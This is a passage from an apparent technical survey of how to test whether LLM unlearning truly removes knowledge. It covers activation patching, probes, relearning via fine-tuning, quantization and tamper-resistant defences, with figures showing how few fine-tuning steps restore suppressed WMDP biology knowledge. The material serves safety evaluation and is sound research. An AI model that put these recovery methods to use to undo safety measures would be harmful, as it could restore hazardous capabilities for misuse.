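Activation patching tests whether activations carry information that a model can use. A researcher runs one model on a text, copies its activations at some layer into a second model processing the same text, and lets the second model's remaining layers compute the output. If the second model still predicts the answer, the copied activations may have carried it.

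Lee and colleagues turned this into a measure called the Unlearning Depth Score, which uses three models: the original, the unlearned model and a never-trained model. Each test item is a question and its correct answer from TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. The researchers split the answer into a lead-in, such as "predominantly writes in the genre of", and the fact itself, such as "historical fiction". They give the models the whole text and record the log-probability that the original assigns to each piece of the fact.

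The first stage copies the never-trained model's activations into the original, one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts the fact. The average fall in the fact's log-probability at layer l is the baseline loss, B_l. It measures how much the original depends on information the never-trained model lacks at that layer. A loss of 2.0 means each token of the fact becomes, on average, about 14% as probable as before, since e⁻² ≈ 0.14. Layers with a loss of 0.05 or less don't count.

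In the second stage, they do the same with the unlearned model's activations and call the loss U_l here. If the unlearned model still carries the fact at that layer, the original can use it and U_l is close to zero. If the fact is gone, U_l should be about as large as B_l. The layer ratio is

r_l = U_l / B_l, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

and the score for the item is the average of these ratios, weighted by the baseline losses:

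score = Σ B_l r_l / Σ B_l.

Suppose the baseline losses at two layers are 2.0 and 1.0, and the losses with the unlearned model are 0.5 and 0.8. The ratios are 0.5/2.0 = 0.25 and 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. The score is (2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.8) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 1.3/3.0, or about 0.43. The second layer has lost most of the fact, but the first layer has kept most of it and has twice the weight in the score.

Limiting each ratio to 1 prevents damage at one layer from hiding knowledge that remains at another. If the second layer's loss were 2.5 instead of 0.8, its ratio would count as 1 and the score would be 0.5. Without the limit, the score would be (0.5 + 2.5)/3.0 = 1, which would look like complete removal even though the first layer still carried most of the fact.

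A model's score is the average over all items. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations help no more than the never-trained model's. The baseline is needed because the original model, which can already produce the answer, finishes every prediction and can recover part of the fact from the rest of the text. It can do this in the first stage too, so the baseline accounts for it.

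### Testing the score on known models

To validate the score, Lee and colleagues applied it to Llama models of three sizes, whose training they controlled to leave out 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set.

| Share of the forget set the model had missed | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
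| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores rise in the right order and roughly match the share of missing data, but only the two middle rows are real tests. The model missing all of the data was also the baseline, so both stages used the same activations and every ratio had to be . The model with no missing data was the original, and putting its own activations back into it should change almost nothing.

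In the middle rows, the model has never seen half of the forget set and has fully learned the rest, so an average near 0.5 shows that the score tracks the share of facts that are missing. It doesn't show that a score of 0.5 on a single fact means the fact is half unlearned.

The score also detected knowledge that the logit lens missed. Lee and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer "I don't know" to the right answers. For the fact "historical fiction", a version of the lens scaled in the same way gave 0.80, which suggests that most of the knowledge was gone, but patching gave 0.21. At layer 13, the lens reading was even worse than it would be for a never-trained model, while patching still recovered about three quarters of the usable information. Their explanation is that training had shifted the activations into a form that the output matrix couldn't decode but the original model's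 later layers could still use. This is a single example, but it shows that the lens can fail even when nobody has trained a model against it.

Results can also vary widely within one model. Another model, fine-tuned to answer "I don't know", scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other facts. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes", which forces deeper changes, but is unrelated to a person's name. Only 21 of the 361 items were yes-or-no questions, so the overall score of 0.08 mostly reflects the other items.

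The score has been validated only on TOFU and on short facts, and a full score requires a never-trained model, which developers of large models rarely have. Without one, they can run the second stage alone and rank models by their average loss. Across 150 unlearned models, this ranking correlated at 0.994 with the ranking by full score, but the losses alone don't show how close a model is to removal. Copying a ruined model's activations into the original would destroy the original's predictions, and because the ratios are capped, the ruined model can score 1.

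### Knowledge that is stored but not active

All three instruments read activations, so they can miss knowledge that the weights hold but the model isn't using. RMU is the clearest case. Using the lens, Łucki and colleagues could read answers from layer 19 onwards in the original Zephyr, but in the RMU version the lens's accuracy was close to chance at every layer. A little fine-tuning still restored almost all of the RMU model's accuracy.

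*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) assumes that the unlearning method RMU fully succeeds in replacing a layer's activations on hazardous text with one random list of numbers, apart from small deviations. It shows that the scores for the next word then vary randomly around values that don't depend on the prompt. The later layers may still store the facts in their weights, but they no longer receive the information about the question that they need to retrieve them, so a tester who reads those layers finds nothing.

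The same thing happens with the related methods in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) that push activations along directions associated with concepts such as sentiment or refusal. The lens failed to find the forgotten knowledge in these models, but fine-tuning them or deleting selected weights could restore accuracy to near its original level.

Patching has the same weakness. If a researcher copies RMU's scrambled activations into the original model, that model will probably lose the answer, and it will look as if RMU had removed the knowledge. In the TOFU experiments, one selected RMU model had a depth score of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for one trained with NPO. Some of RMU's score may come from scrambled activations instead of missing facts, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

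### What a reading can establish

A model computes its outputs from its activations, so for a fixed set of prompts the activations take a middle place in the data processing inequality:

I(Y; outputs) ≤ I(Y; activations) ≤ I(Y; weights).

An internal reading is therefore potentially a stricter test than a benchmark score, but it can still miss knowledge in the weights.

A positive reading is strong evidence of retained knowledge only if the instrument didn't supply the answer. The inequality covers information that comes from the model under test, but a trained probe also gets information from its labels, and patching relies on an original model that already contains the fact. The tester therefore has to apply the same instrument to a never-trained model and find a clearly weaker result. With that control, a positive reading refutes a claim that the method removed those facts. A user still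 might not be able to extract them with a prompt, because the model may never use the information the instrument detected.

A negative reading shows only that this instrument did not find the answer in these activations on these prompts. It is weakest as evidence that the facts are gone when the unlearning method acts on the activations directly, as RMU does, because the method may have disrupted the reading without changing the stored facts. The evidence is stronger if the instrument has found hidden knowledge in other models unlearned by the same method, but even then the weights may still hold the facts.

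## Retraining the model to see what comes back

In a retraining test, the tester trains the unlearned model further on a limited amount of data, then repeats the questions that the model had stopped answering correctly. Because retraining changes the model's weights, the test can find some of the stored facts that probes and other internal readings miss.

If knowledge returns after very little training, as it did in the public RMU model, the unlearning method probably only suppressed it. A few samples can't teach a model hundreds of facts, but they may change the weights enough to undo a general behavior, such as refusing questions about viruses, and that one change can bring all those facts back.

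The speed of recovery is hard to interpret without a comparison. Regaining accuracy after 100 training steps is fast if a never-trained model would need 5,000 steps on the same data, but unremarkable if it would need 120. Deeb and Roger point out that earlier retraining tests lacked a reliable baseline like this. The amount of data is also a problem, because training on only a few facts may fail to restore hidden knowledge and training on many related facts may teach the model the answers.

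### Testing on facts outside the retraining data

Deeb and Roger's test measures accuracy on facts left out of retraining, rather than the speed of relearning. They start with independent facts, so nobody could realistically guess one from the rest. They split these at random into two sets, T and V, and apply the unlearning method to both. They then retrain the model on T and test it on V. Because T contains no information about V, a model that does clearly better than chance on V must have kept some of the answers in its weights.

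The same argument works in terms of mutual information. The retrained weights depend only on the unlearned weights U(θ), the facts in T and chance events during training. If Y is the answer to a question in V and is independent of T, then

I(Y; retrained weights) ≤ I(Y; U(θ), T) = I(Y; U(θ) | T).

The last term is the information about Y that the unlearned weights provide to someone who already knows T. Retraining can make this information easier to use but can't add to it, so the tester can train on hundreds of facts without teaching the model the answers in V.

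Deeb and Roger used four datasets. Three cover facts the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text.

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Where the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Five of ten broad subject categories | Pretraining | The other five categories |
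| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | Some of the MMLU categories |

The original WMDP was unsuitable because some of its questions depend on the same fact. For example, two ask what "grunts" are in Covenant, a hacking tool. Deeb and Roger removed questions that tested a skill using a fixed template, then used an automated measure of similarity to remove near-duplicates. This cut 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. Most of the questions they removed were not true duplicates, but the strict filter makes it less likely that T contains information that answers questions in V.

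They checked independence directly for Random Birthdays by taking a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and training it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. With 157 questions in V, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the best of several runs could easily reach this level by luck.

The main experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer (RIA). Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RIA trains the model on sentences stating the wrong answer options. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-option questions, since a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. They made six passes through the 628 questions in T and tried six learning rates, which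 set the size of each training step. Their main results include only unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of the original model's accuracy on the retain set.

### How much came back

RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the pretrained facts, and RIA lowered it less. After retraining on T, accuracy on V returned close to its original level with all three methods. Deeb and Roger summarise this with

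recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining.

The original model is also retrained, because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. For facts learned during pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

This rate has a flaw, because it gives credit for guessing. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 0.88 × 60% = 52.8%. Chance is 25%, so the model has recovered

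(52.8 − 25) / (60 − 25) ≈ 79%

of the distance from chance to the original score. (This is arithmetic with an invented original score, not a result from the experiments.) A model that had lost everything and guessed would still have a recovery rate of 25/60, or about 42%. The correction makes the result less dramatic, but a model that recovers 79% of the distance has still kept most of the knowledge.

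The 5% limit might have prevented the methods from making deep enough changes, so Deeb and Roger also ran tests that allowed much more damage. On the Years dataset, they made RMU so strong that retain accuracy fell to 25%, and accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining. Even with no protection for the retain set, retraining often brought the facts back.

The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might restore only the facts in T. The test also doesn't suit general skills such as programming, because they are hard to divide into independent parts.

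### Facts added by fine-tuning

On Random Birthdays, recovery was again high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and RIA. Much of that 35% may be guessing. If the original model scored 98%, 35% recovery would mean about 34% accuracy, only 13% of the way from chance to the original score.

These low rates could mean that retraining is bad at recovering birthdays, but another of Deeb and Roger's experiments makes this less likely. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the part of the network that had learned the birthdays stayed intact. Afterward, the model's accuracy was 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and 82% on those it was meant to remember. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to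 83%. Retraining can therefore recover hidden birthdays, so its low recovery rates in the ordinary experiment are reasonable evidence that gradient difference and RIA had removed most of them.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining. They tested only one dataset that was learned through fine-tuning, and its results were fragile. Retraining recovered the birthdays in an earlier version, which accidentally listed a few names twice with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery for gradient difference and RIA disappeared.

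TOFU and some other benchmarks use invented facts because researchers can easily train a comparison model without them. But researchers have to add these facts by fine-tuning, and a method may remove facts learned this way more thoroughly than it would remove pretrained knowledge. Success on TOFU, even after a retraining test, is therefore weak evidence that the same method would remove knowledge of dangerous biology.

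### Retraining on loosely related text

An attacker may not have any of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining on incomplete or public material is enough to bring knowledge back. They chose retraining text that didn't contain the answers to their test questions.

In their clearest experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then applied five unlearning methods. They retrained the models on general facts about the main characters, which GPT-4 had written without using text from the excerpt. They then gave the models the first half of each of 15 passages and measured how closely the continuations matched the book. The average overlap fell from 0.84 to 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent, then rose to 0.78 after retraining. With NPO, it fell to 0.03 and then rose to 0.72. General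 facts about a character can't teach a model the exact wording of a novel, so the unlearned weights must still have held much of that wording.

The researchers also used public articles to write background paragraphs on 15 WMDP questions. After retraining on these, Zephyr-7B answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the options, and a language model scored its answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.92 for the original model, 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after retraining. This result is less convincing than the Harry Potter one because retraining raised the score above the original model's for three of the five methods, so the score probably reflects something besides retained knowledge, such as willingness to answer.

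A simpler experiment suggests why retraining on related text can bring back unlearned material. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony", made it unlearn the pair, and then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model again produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the data, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once. Retraining on one item can therefore bring back another that the model strongly associates with it. If a weakly associated item doesn't return, that is poor evidence that it was removed.

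In the same experiment, gibberish restored the pair only 9% of the time, and Hu and colleagues concluded that retraining works better when its text is related to the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They made Llama-2-7B-Chat forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to restore the authors' full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. The second set restored more names with all three unlearning methods they tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none, even though only the first set contained the forgotten names.

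Yoon, Hong and colleagues also found a problem in how researchers had compared retraining texts. In the BLUR benchmark, researchers made one pass through each text, so the model took more training steps on longer texts. Recovery can also peak partway through training and then fall. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the highest score during training, related text lost most of its advantage. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well. A tester who uses one text and checks only at the end can therefore miss knowledge that another text or an earlier check would have revealed.

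### Recovery by rounding the weights

Developers often store weights at lower precision so that a model needs less memory, a step called quantization. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w by the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits per weight and max|w| is the largest weight in the block, ignoring sign. If max|w| is 200, then Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 8. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 7.8, so most of it survives.

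Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that storing a model's weights at lower precision can undo unlearning. They tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, which uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. Among versions that also protected general ability, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits, while 8 bits made little difference. They attribute the recovery at 4 bits to the small learning rates that unlearning methods use to avoid damaging the model, which leave most weights close enough to their original values to round to the same number.

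One version combined gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set. At full precision, it scored 13.0 on a 100-point measure of how closely it could continue the books' text. A model never trained on the books scored 14.3, so unlearning appeared to have worked completely. At 4 bits, the unlearned model scored 75.6, compared with 13.6 for the never-trained model and 85.3 for the original. The full-precision score was misleading, because rounding uses no text from the books and so can't have taught the model their wording.

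The 83% average overstates recovery because a model never trained on the material can also answer some of the questions. On the news questions, the original model scored 54.4 and a model never trained on the articles scored 36.0 at 4 bits, so the latter would appear to have kept about two thirds of the knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence that uses a larger learning rate on the parts of the network most involved in the target knowledge. With one version of NPO, this reduced the 4-bit score on the books from 70.9 to 16.1. The larger changes survive rounding, but this doesn't show that they removed the text. Failing to recover knowledge by quantization is also weak evidence that it was removed. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that quantization restored little of the invented personal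 information they had added by fine-tuning, although they could recover much of it in another way.

### Whether fine-tuning sets a ceiling

A company that keeps its weights private mainly needs to know what users could extract with prompts, but it can't try every prompt. If fine-tuning always recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt, the company could use fine-tuning to estimate the worst case. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper compared five techniques that change the prompt with six that change the activations or weights, including several kinds of fine-tuning.

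On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much WMDP biology accuracy as the best of the five prompt techniques. On 60 models, fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private prompt technique that the UK AI Security Institute contributed and most of the researchers could not access. Fine-tuning therefore gives a good but imperfect estimate of the worst case, though all 65 models are versions of a single model.

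The table gives results for the best version of each of six methods. Representation rerouting (RR) and RepNoise both disrupt a model's activations on harmful text. MT-Bench measures the quality of longer answers, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt technique | After best change to activations or weights | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 0.78 |
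| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 0.12 |

RR looks excellent when tested only with prompts. The best prompt technique raised its accuracy by two points, and RR had lost little general ability. But changing its activations or weights raised its accuracy by 40 points. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods in the full experiment, a single step on 64 examples restored more than 25 points.

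Fine-tuning may also restore knowledge that no prompt could elicit. A high score after fine-tuning directly measures the risk from a model with public weights, since anyone can run the same 16 steps. When a model is available only through a service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, the score is a reason for caution but doesn't show that users can reach the knowledge.

Even a general collapse in accuracy doesn't prove that a model's knowledge is gone, because retraining can bring it back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied long series of unlearning requests to two models. In some cases accuracy collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set. Prompt attacks, worked examples and quantization didn't restore it, but brief retraining did.

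Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if retraining restores nearly all the original accuracy on the forget set. Some of their retraining used the forget set itself, so part of that recovery may have been new learning. They report one case of forgetting that resisted retraining and left other knowledge intact, which they call only "seemingly irreversible". That caution is justified because they never retrained on more data than the forget set contained, and a longer attempt might have succeeded.

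### Slower retraining and short tests

A developer who expects a retraining test can prepare a model for it. Tamper-resistant training, such as TAR, adjusts the weights so that further training on the forbidden subject makes little progress. It can do this without removing the knowledge, for example by making the first steps of retraining ineffective.

Suppose two models could each regain 35 points of accuracy through retraining. The first regains 2 points per step, and the second, which has had tamper-resistant training, regains 0.05. A 16-step test would measure a gain of 32 points in the first model and 0.8 in the second. The second would appear to have lost the knowledge, but it would regain all 35 points after 700 steps.

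In experiments by Che and colleagues, TAR was the only method that resisted short fine-tuning, and just one of nine attempts raised its accuracy by more than ten points. But the TAR models often struggled to write fluently and scored only 0.12 on MT-Bench. They may have resisted because they relearn more slowly, because they were damaged in general, or because the knowledge was actually removed, and a 16-step test can't distinguish between these explanations. According to Deeb and Roger, TAR's developers found that it was vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model.

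Deeb and Roger ran a longer test on RepNoise, a defence designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. They tried many learning rates and training lengths, and the RepNoise model eventually did as well on V as the original model did after fine-tuning. Testing only one setting could have made the defence look much stronger.

Slowing an attacker still has some value if it makes misuse more expensive. It offers less protection once the weights are public, because an attacker can keep trying different settings and share the restored model. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, and provides a common set of attacks for testing them, including direct fine-tuning and attacks in several languages.

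*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a more specific explanation of why retraining works so well. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. According to the paper's analysis, existing methods mostly change the directions with the most variation, and retraining easily reverses those changes. The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning, targets directions with less variation. In tests on WMDP and the Years dataset, models recovered less knowledge after retraining. This improves on methods that fail within a few steps, but changes that are hard to reverse may still leave the facts in the weights.

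## Recovery tests that teach the model the answer, and the controls against them

Every recovery test adds something to the unlearned model, such as training samples or optimised text. If the model then answers correctly, the knowledge may have come from the model or from what the tester added. If it came from what the tester added, the finding of hidden knowledge is a false alarm. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that this risk undermines much of the evidence against unlearning.

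### Practice on invented authors

Phi-1.5 is a small language model that came out before TOFU, so it can't have learned anything about TOFU's 200 invented authors. Feng and colleagues produced 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, ten for each, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though it had never seen their answers and so couldn't have had them hidden in its weights.

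Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations, regularities in the questions that help a model choose the right option without knowing the fact. For example, the right options may tend to be longer. Practice with the format could also have helped, and so could the split. Feng and colleagues treat each question as if it were about a different person, but there are ten questions per author, so a random split would put questions about many authors on both sides.

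Retraining tests usually guard only against text that states the test answers, as Hu and colleagues did. The Phi-1.5 result shows that this isn't enough, because indirect regularities can also raise a score.

The objection applies more to some of Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning results than to others. In their table, the RMU model reached 62.4% after training on five forget-set samples and 61.6% after training on ten retain-set samples. Feng and colleagues, however, attribute the 62.4% to five retain-set samples. Both sets of samples were scientific text, so the RMU model got no practice at choosing between options. The NPO and DPO models were trained on four-option questions, so practice could explain part of their gains.

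The format of the retraining data can also make a recovery test miss knowledge. Feng and colleagues retrained two models, one that had unlearned biology using multiple-choice questions and one that had unlearned it using documents. Recovery tended to need fewer samples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data.

### A prefix with room for the answers

The second part of the objection concerns the optimised text that raised the RMU model's biology accuracy to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues estimate whether such a prefix could simply contain the answers. Specifying one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right would take

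1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The prefix has 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The first figure is too high because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the answers right. The information-theoretic minimum for 55% accuracy on a random answer key is about 0.29 bits per question, or 380 bits in all, so the prefix has more than enough room.

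But capacity is only an upper bound on how much the prefix encodes. Łucki and colleagues fitted their prefix on six WMDP questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. For the prefix to encode hundreds of other answers, the search would have needed another source for them.

Another possible source of the answers is the original model. As Feng and colleagues describe the method, the search also rewards prefixes that bring the unlearned model's activations close to the original's. By their formula, however, it makes this comparison on the same six questions, and activations on six questions are very unlikely to contain the answers to more than 1,200 others. The prefix more probably changed how the unlearned model responds to questions in general.

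To show that a prefix can inject knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted. They fitted a prefix on this model using seven of the questions, then put the prefix before each question they gave to an untouched copy of Llama. The untouched copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which is about 177 more correct answers.

The prefix may have carried something over from the overfitted model, but it may also have helped the untouched copy use knowledge or shortcuts it already had. Fitting a second prefix on the untouched copy, with the same seven questions, would have helped separate these explanations. The untouched copy's 14-point gain in accuracy still matters because that copy had no unlearning to reverse. The RMU model gained 24 points from its prefix and the NPO model only 16.5, so the NPO gain in particular needs a comparison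 with an ordinary model.

### Letters and open-ended answers

Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy with an optimised prefix when they took the most probable answer letter, but 26.3% when they checked the model's open-ended answers. Interpreting the 26.3% requires the original model's score on open-ended answers. A score near 25% here doesn't mean the model was guessing, since a model that writes freely has no one-in-four chance of being right.

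Feng and colleagues found a similar gap after fine-tuning. Retrained models tended to regain the original accuracy when scored by answer letter, but they did not when scored by the average log-probability of each option's full text. The shortfall was largest for NPO.

The answer format can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In another test, Feng and colleagues measured how often they could find a short text that made a model give the correct answer. RMU and NPO both slightly reduced this success rate relative to the original model when the model only had to prefer the right letter over the other three. When it had to write out the answer, RMU still reduced the rate, but NPO increased it.

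One explanation for these gaps is that the tests restored the models' ability to choose between visible options, but little knowledge of biology. Another is that the models had the facts but could not write them fluently. To tell which is right, researchers need a model that never learned the facts.

### Pretraining without the hazardous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models by filtering the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered data and the others on versions from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

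The strong filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model compiled from the WMDP forget set. It removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of a final stage richer in science. A weaker version used a trained classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the final stage and kept those classified as harmless. In tests on labelled documents, the list caught about 98% of the relevant ones, so the filtered models are close, but not identical, to models that never trained on such material.

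O'Brien and colleagues also tested how accurately WMDP's biology questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, so the researchers set these aside as answerable by shortcuts. The table shows accuracy on these questions and on the rest.

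| Training data | All questions | Answerable by shortcuts | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

A model that has read almost none of the hazardous material can thus score about 40% on the full set, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also used a cloze format, which leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probability of each answer's text. The filtered models scored about at chance in this format.

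The low scores weren't due to unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions, each model's accuracy on the remaining questions rose by only about two points. The models had already seen much such material, so the same training might still help a model that had seen less.

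### Retraining models that never learned

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the WMDP forget set, 24,453 documents on the hazardous subjects. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as existing defences added after pretraining. These documents teach the subjects directly, so the result measures how hard the knowledge is to learn, and any gain may be new learning.

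A milder test answers Feng and colleagues better. The researchers repeated the retraining with Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' accuracy on hazardous biology did not change, but models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text, quickly lost their protection. Since the articles taught nothing measurable to the filtered models, which lacked the hazardous knowledge, the circuit-breaking models must already have had most of what they regained.

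Tests on the filtered models also produced false alarms. One attack optimised changes to the models' activations to make them answer 32 practice questions correctly. It worked surprisingly well on other multiple-choice questions but failed in the cloze format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for choosing an option. This supports the first explanation for the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended answers.

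In another experiment, they trained models on biology documents that a language model had rewritten to be false. This often raised the filtered models' scores. False statements can't teach true facts, so the researchers suggest that the training made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. If an unlearned model's score had risen the same way, it would have looked like the model had recovered knowledge.

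### The limits of filtering

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract. Because the abstract supplies the answer, doing well with it doesn't show whether the weights contain the knowledge. It does show that a model without the knowledge can still help someone who has found the right paper.

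The experiment covered one subject and one fairly small model size, and stronger attacks might have worked. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training documents would be harder to get than computing power. They also note that filtering out toxic text has not made models similarly robust, perhaps because a tendency to be abusive doesn't depend on precise facts from a few documents.

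Later work has made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing individual tokens gives a better balance between what a model loses and what it keeps, according to *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to suppress knowledge during pretraining. The benefit grew with model size but weakened when the intervention was delayed.

### Running the same test on a never-trained model

Running the same recovery test on a never-trained model can show that the test doesn't work. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining with plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any unlearned model, but the never-trained model didn't improve either. The retraining data included the forget set, so a working test should have taught the never-trained model something. The unlearned models' apparent resistance was therefore uninformative.

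When the test does work, unlearned models can recover more or less than the comparison model. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on 20 examples of a class they were meant to forget. Every unlearned model then produced fewer images of that class than a retrained comparison model on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. These are single runs, but recovery scores without a comparison model would not have shown this difference.

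*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trained unlearned classifiers on five forget-set samples. Models unlearned with SSD and POUR-D regained 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than models trained from scratch without it, and still performed well on the rest. This is reasonable evidence that they had kept some knowledge of the forgotten material. Models unlearned with SCRUB also recovered within four or five passes through the data, but their accuracy on everything else was zero. A classifier that gives every input the forgotten label would produce the same result without any stored knowledge.

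General damage can mislead a tester in the opposite way. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent damaged a Zephyr model so badly that it answered only 26.3% of general questions correctly. Retraining raised general accuracy to 54.5% and forget-set accuracy by 16.5 points. The paper attributes this to the repair of a collapsed model, so the forget-set gain isn't evidence that unlearning had hidden the target knowledge specifically. But a short repair can't have taught the model all the general knowledge it regained, so much of what looked destroyed had survived.

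Matching a never-trained model on one test doesn't prove removal either. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited small models to suppress a secret, then trained them on background text that didn't contain it. The edited model gave the secret a probability below 0.0026 for all 50 steps, and a model with random starting weights stayed below 0.016. But a probe could still read the secret perfectly from the edited model, and training on the secret itself brought it back in one step.

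Developers who don't have a model that was never trained on the material can choose retraining data that couldn't have taught the answers. Deeb and Roger did this with facts that are independent by design. WMDP allows a rougher version of this check because it covers subjects as different as biology and cybersecurity. In *Beyond Forgetting*, training on samples from either subject restored unlearned knowledge of the other, though biology papers don't teach cybersecurity. Where the samples were questions, practice at answering them could have contributed, but full recovery from a few samples of the other subject suggests that unlearning suppressed both subjects in one general way, which training on either can undo.

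### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering requires developers to know what to remove before they train the model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues tried to get similar protection after training. They first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method. They then use distillation, training a new model with random weights to reproduce the suppressed model's output probabilities. The new model never receives the old weights, so knowledge that doesn't appear in the suppressed model's outputs has little chance of passing to it.

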